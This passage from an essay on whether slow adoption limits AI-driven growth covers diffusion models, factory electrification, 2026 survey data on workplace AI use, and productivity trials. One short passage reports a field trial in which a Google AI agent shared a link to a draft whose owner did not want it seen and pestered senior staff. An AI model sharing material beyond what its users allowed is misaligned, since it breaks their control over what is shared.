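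| Information capital's share of all capital | A rise towards 100% | Yes, mainly in software and other intellectual property |
| Productivity outside information technology | Faster growth, if official figures miss gains in computing | No |

In Nordhaus's model, growth reaches 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of income. If capital's share keeps rising at its pace since 2000, it would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would need more than a century to reach a similar share of all capital. In *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson stresses that the evidence rejects four of the model's six predictions, though Nordhaus calls one of those four ambiguous.

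The tests provide good evidence that a singularity had not begun by about 2015, but they are less useful for predicting one. Nordhaus extends past trends at a steady pace, whereas the approach to a singularity would accelerate, so his dates could be much too late. Capital's share of income can also rise for reasons unrelated to computers, such as higher housing costs.

The data in these tests end before ChatGPT's release, but Nordhaus's (2021) data and code are public, so other economists can repeat the tests. The heavy spending on chips and data centres since 2023 has probably raised information capital's share. But firms can buy computers without becoming more productive, so productivity growth would be the more important result in any rerun.

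### AI capability and economic output

Measures of AI itself do show a recent acceleration. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so models that took different tests can be compared. Epoch AI reported in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* (2025) that the best score had risen by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. *The Epoch Brief* of November 2026 put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at a record 174, five points above the previous best and ahead of the earlier trend.

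This series is short, and its scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale by giving one 2024 model 130 points and one 2025 model 150, so a score of 174 does not mean 16% more ability than a score of 150. One change of pace in a few years of data is also far less than the sustained acceleration that Kurzweil's law describes.

Even if capability keeps accelerating, weak links and slow adoption may hold back output because, as Nordhaus puts it, "the economy does not run on bits alone". Some of AI's most impressive results, such as proofs of mathematical theorems, also have almost no market price, so they add very little to GDP.

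Suppose AI learns to do tasks that make up 5% of the economy's costs. If it did them all for free, costs would fall by 5%. Spread over ten years of adoption, that saving would add about half a percentage point to annual growth, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Making the AI ten times better at the same tasks would not cut costs further. Growth would speed up only if AI took on new tasks at an increasing rate and firms used it for them. A more capable model that nobody uses adds to GDP only what its makers spent building it.

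## How long earlier technologies took to spread

Firms and households have usually taken years or decades to bring a new technology into regular use. According to the economic objection, that delay limits how fast innovation can proceed. If so, we need to know what caused past delays and how short they can get.

### Why adoption follows an S-curve

American farmers began planting hybrid corn on a large scale in the early 1930s. Breeders make the seed by crossing genetically different plants, and it can yield more than either parent. In *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957), the economist Zvi Griliches fitted an S-curve to hybrid corn's share of corn land in each state and district:

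share = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt))).

Here t is time, K is the ceiling, a sets when the rise happens and b sets how steep it is. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/b years. In Iowa b was about 1, so this took a little over four years. Alabama started about a decade later and moved more slowly.

Griliches traced these differences to profit, and repeated the argument for a wider audience in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960). Seed companies entered the best markets first, and farmers switched faster where hybrids added more to their income. But his curve includes only time, not profit, and he later recalled that he had not been entirely happy with that.

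People also copy one another. The marketing scholar Frank Bass built imitation into *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), which he tested on eleven household products. If F is the share of the market that has already bought, his equation is

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F).

The constant p measures how readily people buy on their own initiative, and q measures how strongly existing buyers influence the rest. If p is 0.02 and q is 0.4, with time in years, 2% of the market buys per year at the start. When half have bought, the rate is (0.02 + 0.2) × 0.5, or 11% a year. At 90%, it falls to 3.8% because few potential buyers remain.

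In this example, half the market has bought after 7.4 years. If p and q both double, every stage takes half as long, so the equation has no minimum adoption time. The equation also assumes, as *The Bass Model* explains, that everyone in the target market eventually buys, so it can't describe a product that most people never want.

Other delays occur because a technology depends on things that are not yet in place. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) gives the example of the car, which needed roads, filling stations and repair shops. Users may also have to learn new skills, and businesses may have to reorganise.

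Old equipment slows adoption too. Suppose an old machine costs 10 a year to run, a new one costs 6, and buying either adds 5 a year. A new firm will choose the new machine, which costs 11 a year in total instead of 15. A firm that already owns the old machine will keep it, because running it costs 10 a year and switching would cost 11. The better technology then spreads only as old machines wear out or new firms open.

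### Adoption lags across countries

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn inferred most arrival dates from how use of a technology grew in each country. Growth tends to be fastest just after a technology arrives and then slows, so the bend in a country's usage curve indicates how long the technology has been there. They took the curve's general shape from American data and discarded about a third of the estimates as implausible or imprecise. An earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008), dates the arrival of steam and motor merchant ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria.

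In that draft, technologies invented ten years later reached countries 4.3 years sooner on average, and the trend began long before computers. Fink and colleagues have since applied a similar method to 31 technologies in 139 countries. These are some of their averages:

| Technology | Invention date used | Average adoption lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
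| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Tractors | 1892 | 65 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Wind power | 1978 | 23 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 2G mobile networks | 1991 | 8 |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | 7 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Lags have become much shorter, though solar power and electric cars are large exceptions. The dates are also debatable. Electric cars were on sale around 1900, so their lag would be more than a century if counted from then instead of from a 1973 General Motors prototype.

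The data also cover fewer years for recent technologies. The 4G data end in 2023, 14 years after the first network opened, so they cannot include a lag of 40 years. This exaggerates the recent fall in adoption lags, but it does not explain the fall between steamships and cars, since both have more than a century of data.

The date a technology first arrives in a country also does not show how much the country uses it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) distinguishes arrival from intensity of use, meaning how much a country uses a technology after allowing for the country's income. Across 25 technologies, the gap between rich and poor countries has narrowed in arrival dates but widened in intensity of use. The paper's trend line implies that non-Western countries use a technology invented in 1820 about 55% as intensively as Western ones,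 but a technology invented in 1980 only about 25% as intensively.

Comin and Martí Mestieri calculate that differences in when technologies arrived and how intensively they were used account for about three quarters of the growth in the income gap between these groups since 1820. So an invention can reach nearly every country quickly while most people still get little from it.

### Kurzweil's consumer products

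Kurzweil argues that adoption is accelerating along with invention. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he charts how long various products took to reach a quarter of the American population. The last column below uses his end dates but counts from when the public could first buy the product or, for radio, hear regular broadcasts.

| Product | Kurzweil's starting date | Years to a quarter of Americans | Years from public launch |
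|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 1897 | 31 | 8 (from 1920) |
| Television | 1926 | 26 | 13 (from 1939) |
| Personal computer | 1975 | 16 | 16 |
| Mobile phone | 1983 | 13 | 13 |
| World Wide Web | 1991 | 7 | 7 |

Kurzweil counts the adoption time of radio and television from early patents and demonstrations, but he counts the mobile phone's from the first commercial American network. If he counted from the first handheld call, in 1973, the mobile phone would have taken 23 years to spread. When every product is counted from its public launch, adoption times no longer decline steadily, and radio spread almost as fast as the Web.

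The products on his chart are also unusually easy to adopt. A household can buy a radio and use it the same evening. The Web spread quickly partly because it ran on computers and telephone lines that people already had. The cross-country data, which include steelmaking and farm machinery, are better evidence than his chart for his general claim that lags have shortened, but they don't show a smooth decline that can safely be extended.

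### Electricity in American factories

Factory electrification is the best-known case of slow adoption, largely because of the economic historian Paul David. In his 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer*, he used it to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity growth.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts that ran along the ceilings, and belts carried power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows under the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when only a few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop every machine in a room.

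American manufacturers probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983). At first, most replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. Later they gave each group of machines its own motor, which typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But fuel for power was at most about 3% of production costs, so this saved less than 1% of those costs.

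The larger gain came from putting a motor on every machine. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and move them when the work changed. Without heavy shafts overhead, buildings could be lighter and had room for cranes. Warren Devine quotes an engineering professor who reported in 1901 that output often rose by 20 to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers.

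The change took decades despite the large gains, partly because many owners had factories that still worked and it didn't pay to scrap them, as in the machine example above. Cheap power from central stations also became widely available only after about 1914. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, just over half in 1919 and 78% in 1929. One shoe factory in Maine kept its shafts until 1962.

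In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) report that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

Adjusted for inflation, hourly wages were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, mainly because mass immigration from Europe had ended. Higher wages gave employers a strong reason to get more from each worker just as electric factories made that easier.

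Productivity surged about 40 years after factories installed their first electric motors. Motors and power stations kept improving throughout that time because early customers, such as printers and textile mills, already benefited from clean, steady power. Partial adoption was enough to fund further improvements, which is evidence against the idea that innovation must wait for each step to spread fully.

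### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, offers a general explanation for such delays. A firm that adopts a major technology also has to invest in training, new procedures and reorganisation. Official statistics count the cost of that work but mostly leave out the value of what it creates.

Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a year, and their employer assigns ten of them to redesign the business around a new technology. Output falls to 90, so measured productivity drops by 10%, although the firm has gained a valuable new way of working. When the ten return and the new system is running, output reaches 115. Measured productivity then jumps 28% in one year, but part of that is the return on the redesign, which was never counted as an investment. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises above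 its starting point, roughly like a J.

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimate that American productivity at the end of 2017 would be about 16% higher if statistics counted all the investments tied to computer hardware and software. So slow measured growth doesn't prove that firms are ignoring an invention. But a useless technology can also slow measured growth, since firms spend money on reorganising in both cases. Measured productivity later rises only if the technology is useful, and investors have to decide before they can see whether it will.

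### Skipping steps

Many users skip steps in a technology's development, although the economic objection assumes that people must use the result of each step before funders can earn a return. For example, many companies went straight from Windows XP to Windows 7, skipping Windows Vista.

Suppose a phone maker releases a model every year and customers replace their phones every three years. Each model reaches about a third of customers, and each customer skips two models out of three. If the maker released a model every month, customers would skip 35 out of 36 but still buy the same number of phones a year, because sales in this example depend on how often people replace their phones. The maker would have to pay for all 36 models out of the same sales, so people limit the total budget for progress more than they limit the number of steps.

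Whole countries can skip technologies too, which economists call leapfrogging. Much of sub-Saharan Africa never had more than one or two landlines per hundred people before mobile phones arrived. M-Pesa, launched in Kenya in 2007, let people who had never had a bank account send money by phone. Comin (2016) notes that mobile phones and the internet reached rich and poor countries only a few years apart.

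Fink and colleagues find that developing economies now have 35% more 4G coverage than advanced ones for their level of income. But they count everyone within range of a signal, including people with no phone, so the figure is better evidence of access than of use.

A population can leapfrog a technology, as when a town gets mobile phones without ever having had landlines. This doesn't show that technologies can advance without customers, because buyers elsewhere had already paid to develop the mobile phone. People also can't skip everything a technology depends on, and the town's phone mast still needs electricity.

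### Technologies without enough customers

The supersonic airliner Concorde worked well technically. It carried passengers from 1976 to 2003 and flew from London to New York in about three and a half hours. Airlines had taken options on more than 70 aircraft, but almost all the airlines withdrew, and only the British and French national carriers put Concorde into service, with 14 aircraft between them. Concorde used a lot of fuel for its roughly 100 seats, and its sonic boom led many countries to ban supersonic flight over land.

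No airline has offered supersonic flights since Concorde retired. This fits the economic objection that the next step does not happen when a technology has too few customers. But the British and French governments had paid to develop Concorde, partly for prestige, and they kept paying after most of the market had gone. Governments can fund one step that goes well beyond what customers want, even if a long series of such steps is harder to sustain.

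The satellite-phone company Iridium spent about $5 billion on its network and went bankrupt in 1999, less than a year after opening it to customers. The first investors lost most of their money. New owners bought the system for about $25 million. With so little to earn back, they built a lasting business and later replaced the satellites. A failed investment can therefore leave behind cheap equipment that makes later progress easier to fund.

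### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest case that AI will also spread slowly. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can control, comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing AI methods from developing useful products, and both from adoption and diffusion. A new model may appear in months, but products need testing in real conditions, and organisations need time to change their work and rules. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool was widely used but turned out to miss two thirds of cases.

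They also think these limits slow invention. Self-driving cars improve through driving, but companies can put more of them on the road only as they become safer, so the technology can't improve faster than the public allows. Passing a bar exam doesn't show that a system can do a lawyer's job, and people can find out whether it can only by trying it on real cases. If they are right, the time people take to adopt a technology directly limits part of innovation, even when money is plentiful.

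In September 2025 they published a guide to the essay, explaining that "normal" does not mean trivial or predictable, and that releasing a product is different from people changing how they work. A figure Altman gave the previous month illustrates the difference. Before GPT-5 came out, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users used its reasoning models on a given day, although OpenAI had released the first of these almost a year earlier.

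That November, Narayanan and Kapoor published an article with members of the AI Futures Project, who expect much faster change. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that such a system would not be normal if it were developed and deployed soon. The disagreement is therefore partly about what AI will be able to do, which the history of how earlier technologies spread cannot settle.

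### How far AI resembles the earlier cases

AI differs from electricity in ways that could shorten the delay. Most users already have the phones and computers they need. Once a firm has connected its systems to an AI service, the supplier can replace the model overnight, so later improvements may reach the firm almost immediately. The firm still has to notice what the new model can do and use it for different work, which the slow uptake of reasoning models suggests can take time.

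Unlike the dynamo, AI can also help with its own adoption, for example by writing the software that connects it to a company's records or by teaching employees to use it. Learning and reorganisation, which caused much of the delay in earlier cases, could therefore get faster as AI improves. Some delays would remain. Faster analysis would not shorten a medical trial that has to follow patients for five years, and a court or regulator may insist on a human decision.

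New firms can also avoid the delay of reorganising, because they have no old layout to replace. They can organise around AI from the first day and take customers from slower rivals. Electrified factories spread partly this way, through new construction in the 1920s, but the process still took a decade. A software firm can grow much faster than a factory, but a new bank or hospital also has to obtain licences and earn trust.

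The lags in these studies are averages over many countries, while a runaway in AI research could start in a single company. If developers use their own systems to build better ones, they are the first users of each new system. The 45-year average therefore has little bearing on that case, though the company would still have to pay for the work.

The historical samples are also biased, but in the opposite direction, because they cover only technologies that spread widely enough for governments and researchers to collect data on them in dozens of countries. They leave out Concorde and the many inventions that never found a market. Most people never adopt the typical invention, so it has no adoption lag to measure.

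## How fast people and firms are taking up AI

The number of people using AI has grown quickly, but the share of work they do with it has grown much more slowly. In August 2026, about 40% of American workers used generative AI (which produces text, images, audio or video on request) for their jobs. Time spent using it made up about 5% of all US working hours, and workers estimated that it saved about 2%.

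### Workers who use it

Every three months, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 online and ask those with jobs, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The share answering yes rose from 31% in late 2024 to 45% in May 2026 (Bick, Blandin and Deming, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, 2026). In August it fell to 40.5%, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*.

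About 3,500 workers answer each survey, which gives a margin of error of roughly two percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall. A change in who joined the online panel could explain it. The polling company Gallup found no such drop. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reported that 30% of American employees used AI at least a few times a week in the second quarter, and Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the August figure at 32%. One low reading is therefore poor evidence that workers are giving up AI.

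### Firms that use it

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses from a pool of 1.2 million, asking whether each business used AI "in any of its business functions" in the previous two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reproduces the results, in which the share reporting AI use rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026.

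Comparisons with earlier years are risky because the Census Bureau has changed its survey question. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", and *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that about 10% of firms said yes. The broader question that followed nearly doubled the figure with no change in what firms were doing. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that the wording changed again in October 2026, when an executive order led the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI" instead of AI. The first two results after that change were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new term doesn't seem to have confused many firms.

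If every firm eventually uses AI, the rise over those eleven months implies an S-curve with a steepness of about 0.5 a year, half what Griliches found for hybrid corn in Iowa. At this rate, adoption would take nearly nine years to go from 10% to 90% of firms, and half of American firms would be using AI by about the end of 2028. We can't tell from eleven months of data what share of firms will eventually use AI, so these figures describe the current pace and are a weak forecast.

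Other counts of firms give much higher figures. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives with the help of central banks for *Firm Data on AI*. The payments company Ramp counts how many of its business customers paid for an AI product each month, and the St. Louis Fed publishes the results in *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). The consulting firm McKinsey surveys people about their employers, most recently in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026).

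| Source | Who or what it covers | Date | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Representative sample of American employers | To 1 November 2026 | 25% |
| Ramp | More than 85,000 American businesses in its payment records | September 2026 | 56% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% |
| McKinsey | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | May to June 2026 | 89% |

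Much of the gap comes from firm size. In the Census figures, 41% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 23% of those with one to four. Benaich points out in *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) that 36% of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, a tiny fraction of all firms. Large firms matter more to the economy, though. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) that the 18% of firms using AI last winter employed 32% of workers.

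European figures are similar. According to Eurostat, 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. Human Progress quotes a survey in which the share of European workers using AI on the job rose from 26% in 2024 to 52% in 2026. Use is far lower across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, where probably less than 10% of people use AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026).

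### Compared with the personal computer and the internet

Bick, Blandin and Deming modelled their questions on ones the US government asked about computers between 1984 and 2003, so adoption can be compared on the same definition. About 55% of working-age Americans used generative AI nearly three years after ChatGPT's launch. By comparison, 20% used a personal computer three years after IBM launched its model in 1981, and about 30% used the internet three years after it opened to commercial traffic in 1995. At work, generative AI reached about 44% adoption in a third of the time that personal computers took.

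Part of this lead comes from the difference in price. The first IBM PC cost more than $1,500, and a firm had to buy one for each desk, while anyone with a phone or computer can try a chatbot for free. A yes-or-no question also puts someone who asks a chatbot for a synonym once a month in the same group as someone who works with it all day. The comparison is good evidence that people try AI sooner than they tried computers, but it doesn't show that their work is changing sooner.

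### How much work people do with it

Since August 2025 the survey has also covered specific tasks. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*) show each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation, taken from an official list, and ask which they do and which of those they regularly do with AI.

They call the result "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use AI. But only about 3% of tasks have a rate of use above 50%, and the highest is 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information. For tasks such as driving a truck or taking a patient's measurements, the rate is zero. People who don't realise that a program contains AI won't report using it, so the true rates are somewhat higher.

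Firms use AI just as narrowly. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer business functions, such as sales. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, more than two thirds of executives used AI themselves, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week.

AI companies record actual use, so their data don't depend on people's memories. For its Economic Index, Anthropic sorts conversations with its Claude models by work task, and OpenAI and Microsoft have published similar studies. Bick and colleagues compared three of these datasets with their own survey and found only weak agreement among the four, with every correlation below 0.4. More than 15% of OpenAI's chats were classified as editing documents, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations whose official task list includes editing. Most people edit as part of another task, such as preparing a legal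 document, and the software that sorts the chats usually can't identify the user's job. Chat records also leave out people who don't use AI, so they can't provide an adoption rate.

### What people say they gain

Workers who used AI in the past week also estimate how much longer their work would have taken without it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) puts the total time saved at 1.4% of all working hours in late 2024 and 2.2% in May 2026. This increase of about half a percentage point a year is too small to stand out in national productivity figures.

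The increase came almost entirely from new users. The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* estimated that users saved an average of 5.4% of their own hours in late 2024. By May 2026, 39% of workers had used AI in the past week, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which implies a saving of about 5.5% per user. AI models became far more capable in those eighteen months, yet the typical user saved hardly any more time.

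The survey may miss the largest gains because its top answer is "more than 4 hours" a week. Someone whose weekly savings rose from five hours to thirty would give the same answer both times. But few people are near that limit. In a separate Census Bureau survey, *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), more than half of people who had used AI in the past week said it saved them two hours or less.

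Yotzov and colleagues found that 89% of executives said AI had not affected sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90% said it had not affected employment. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Tabarrok reports that in the Census Bureau's much larger sample, 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed their total employment in the past six months.

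### Where "90% use AI and 6% see results" comes from

McKinsey's survey does not support the popular claim that almost 90% of companies use AI but only 6% see results. Ming Lu, an adviser at the investment firm KKR, cites the survey for this claim at the top of a Fortune commentary, *The paradox at the core of the AI revolution* (2026).

The first number is roughly right for McKinsey's respondents, though the 88% that Lu uses is from the 2025 edition. The 6% are what McKinsey calls "high performers", respondents who attributed at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit to AI and also described its value as "significant". Only 92 people met both conditions. A much larger group, 37%, said that AI had contributed something to profit, compared with 39% in the 2025 edition (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025). A fairer summary would be that nearly nine in ten use AI, nearly four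 in ten see some profit from it and one in seventeen sees a lot.

The lack of change is still surprising. Suppose a firm has sales of 100, a wage bill of 30 and an operating profit of 10. If AI saved 2.1% of the wage bill, profit would rise by 0.63, or about 6%, before the cost of the AI. An average firm that turned its workers' time savings into profit would pass McKinsey's 5% mark, but almost no firms do. Workers may be spending the saved time on other things, or firms may have passed the savings on to customers because of competition. Workers may also be overestimating how much time they save.

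### What experiments show

There is good reason to suspect that people overestimate how much time AI saves them. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Those tasks took 19% longer than the others, but the programmers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster.

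Earlier studies mostly found gains. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang ran an online experiment on short writing tasks in 2023. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed customer-support agents while their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. Zheyuan Cui and colleagues combined three randomised trials at large companies, and Eleanor Dillon and colleagues ran a single trial across dozens of firms.

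| Study | People | AI tested | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | 453 professionals | ChatGPT, early 2023 | 40% less time, with better quality |
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | 5,172 support agents | Assistant built on GPT-3 | 15% more problems solved per hour |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 programmers | GitHub Copilot, 2022–23 | 26% more tasks completed |
| Dillon and colleagues | 7,137 office workers | Microsoft Copilot, 2023–24 | Regular users spent 31% less time on email, with no clear change in meetings |
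| METR | 16 expert programmers | Tools of early 2025 | 19% more time |

These results conflict less than they seem to. The support agents who gained most were new to the job, while the most experienced gained almost nothing. METR's programmers were experts on their own projects. The estimates are also imprecise. The 26% in the study by Cui and colleagues could plausibly be from 6% to 46%.

All of these models are far weaker than those on sale in late 2026, and better evidence is becoming harder to get. METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and newer tools. Tasks took about 18% less time with AI for the ten who had been in the first trial, and about 4% less for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. But METR (2026) considers these data unreliable because many programmers refused to take part if it meant doing some tasks without AI, so the trial missed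 the people and tasks likely to benefit most. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) warns against citing the result as an 18% gain, as many posts had done. In a passage quoted in *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, METR says AI was probably helping programmers more by early 2026, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

Individual gains from AI need not show up in pay or working hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots should affect, such as journalism and software development, and linked the answers to official records. They compared users with non-users before and after chatbots arrived, and workers whose employers encouraged AI use with those whose employers did not. Time savings averaged about 3%.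 Effects on earnings and hours were close to zero in every occupation, and they could rule out average effects larger than 1%. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents that could do long tasks on their own, so they are weak evidence about 2026.

### Small teams inside slow companies

*The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026), published at the end of November, relays what executives keep telling Ethan Mollick, who studies innovation at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. They say that in almost every company that has adopted AI aggressively, a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times as productive as they were a year earlier, finishing projects that used to occupy dozens of people for months. By their account, the company as a whole doesn't boom, and instead gets political infighting and confusion over who coordinates the work.

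These are executives' impressions, and nobody has measured the gains. Whether they fit the flat averages depends on how large the gains are. If a company of 10,000 has ten such teams of three, and each member does the work of ten people, the company gains the equivalent of 270 workers, or 2.7%, which could go unnoticed in its accounts. If each did the work of a hundred, the gain would be about 30%, and an executive could miss it only if the rest of the company had no use for what the teams produced.

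Mollick blames the design of AI products, which AI companies build for one person working with one AI or directing many. A firm that gives AI to 10,000 employees therefore "simply has 10,000 private AI accounts". This fits the trial by Dillon and colleagues, in which workers could cut their own time on email but couldn't shorten a meeting without everyone else's agreement.

Executives told Axios much the same in November. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) reports that most companies have bought access to AI without working out what to do next. One executive had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what the spending had achieved. Brian Elliott, a workplace consultant, said that AI has sped up writing code but not deciding what to do with the code. Those decisions are now a weak link of the kind Jones and Tonetti describe.

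Some companies are holding back on purpose. Banks, for example, worry about who pays if an AI agent uses a customer's account to buy something the customer didn't want. Rob Hornby of the consulting firm AlixPartners told Peck that anyone who might be liable "is just stopping the activity". Consultants have an interest in telling companies they need to transform, and Hornby also said the confusion brings his firm a lot of business.

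### Slow organisations or missing abilities

McKinsey's Tara Balakrishnan thinks "the organization's ability to absorb change" increasingly limits adoption. Lu agrees and blames accumulated bureaucracy. The productivity J-curve and "AI as Normal Technology" rest on the same view. McKinsey's survey seems to support it, since nearly three quarters of high performers have fundamentally redesigned some of their work, compared with a quarter of other respondents. But firms whose work suits AI have more reason to redesign it, so the redesign may not have caused the high performers' profits.

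The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Thoughts on AI progress* (2025) that people use slow diffusion as an excuse for abilities that AI still lacks, above all the ability to learn a job by doing it. New employees become valuable by picking up the company's habits and learning from their mistakes, but the models he was writing about began each task without that experience. In his view, an AI that could learn this way should spread faster than companies can hire people, because it could read all of a company's documents within minutes and the company could copy it once it was trained. Employers already know how to take on new workers, and in the United States they hire about five million a month.

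Mollick gives an example of the judgment that AI agents can still lack. Researchers at Google placed an agent on more than 20 real teams for five months. It did a lot of useful work, but it also posted a link to an unfinished draft that the owner didn't want anyone to see, and it bothered senior people with minor problems. Redesigning the company would not have fixed these mistakes, because they came from the agent's poor judgment about what to share and when to raise a problem.

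Patel's argument doesn't easily explain why people who do the same work differ in their use of AI. Bick and colleagues found that within a single task, some workers use AI and most don't, although all of them could use the same models. Clerical workers use it less than its abilities would predict, possibly because of privacy rules, while people with a lot of independence at work use it more. Workers who have used AI for longer also use it for more tasks. An AI that learned the job by itself might remove the need for that experience, but not the privacy rules or the banks' fear of liability.

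The flat savings per user fit both accounts, because either firms failed to make use of much better models or the models improved at everything except what ordinary jobs required. METR's programmers are better evidence for Patel's account. Early AI tools slowed them down even though they worked largely on their own, with few managers or procedures to hinder them. Within about a year, the tools had become good enough that many wouldn't work without AI, and they had needed no reorganisation to adopt it.

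A large company could test the explanations by giving some teams its current AI and others an AI that can learn on the job, and letting half the teams in each group redesign their work. If organisations are the obstacle, redesign should raise output even with the current AI, and if Patel is right, the AI that learns should raise output even without redesign. A rougher test is to compare new companies, which have nothing to reorganise, with established rivals using the same models. If the new companies don't produce more per worker, slow organisations can't be the main problem. Companies could also publish their reasons for abandoning AI projects, because adoption figures don't show whether the legal department or constant mistakes stopped a project.

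The economic objection assumes that adoption takes some minimum time, however capable the models become. That holds if slow organisations cause the delay, because they would go on delaying the returns from each new model. But if the delay comes from abilities that AI still lacks, today's slow adoption is weak evidence of how fast firms would take up an AI that had them.

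## Who has paid for each step, and whether they can go on paying

Slow adoption can hold back innovation only if funders run out of money or patience while they wait for customers. So far they have kept paying, but the price of each step has risen quickly. Several of the largest technology companies now spend more on buildings and equipment, largely for AI, than their businesses generate in cash.

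### Two forecasts about money

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil denied that the growth of the 1990s had been a bubble. He calculated that shares, then worth about $20 trillion, should be worth three times as much, because investors expected steady growth and he expected growth to accelerate. He thought investors would adopt his view over the next several years, giving the market "a strong continuing updraft".

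Instead, the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 41%, from about 1,320 at the end of 2000 to 777 in October 2002. The Nasdaq Composite, which contains more technology companies, lost 55% over the same period. The S&P 500 first closed at three times its end-of-2000 level in March 2021. By the end of 2025 it had reached 5.2 times that level, a rise of 6.8% a year before dividends, but after inflation it still hadn't quite tripled.

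Kurzweil also expected the economy's growth rate to keep doubling about every decade. At that pace, it would have risen from 3.5% a year in 2001 to nearly 20% by 2026, but American growth has averaged about 2%.

Computers did improve enormously over those years, so part of his mistake was about who would profit. Competition passes much of the gain from cheaper technology to customers, as happened with his speech-recognition software. Many people who paid for the internet companies and telephone cables of the 1990s lost their money, and other people paid for the next step. Funding can continue for years even when funders are wrong about their returns.

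The science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling wrote for Edge (2013) that a singularity "has no business model" and that no major power group wanted to bring one about. Google had just hired Kurzweil, but Sterling thought a firmly commercial company would never finance the end of the human era. He had made the same complaint in a 2004 talk, summarised by the Long Now Foundation, in which he compared the singularity to an idea from the dot-com bubble.

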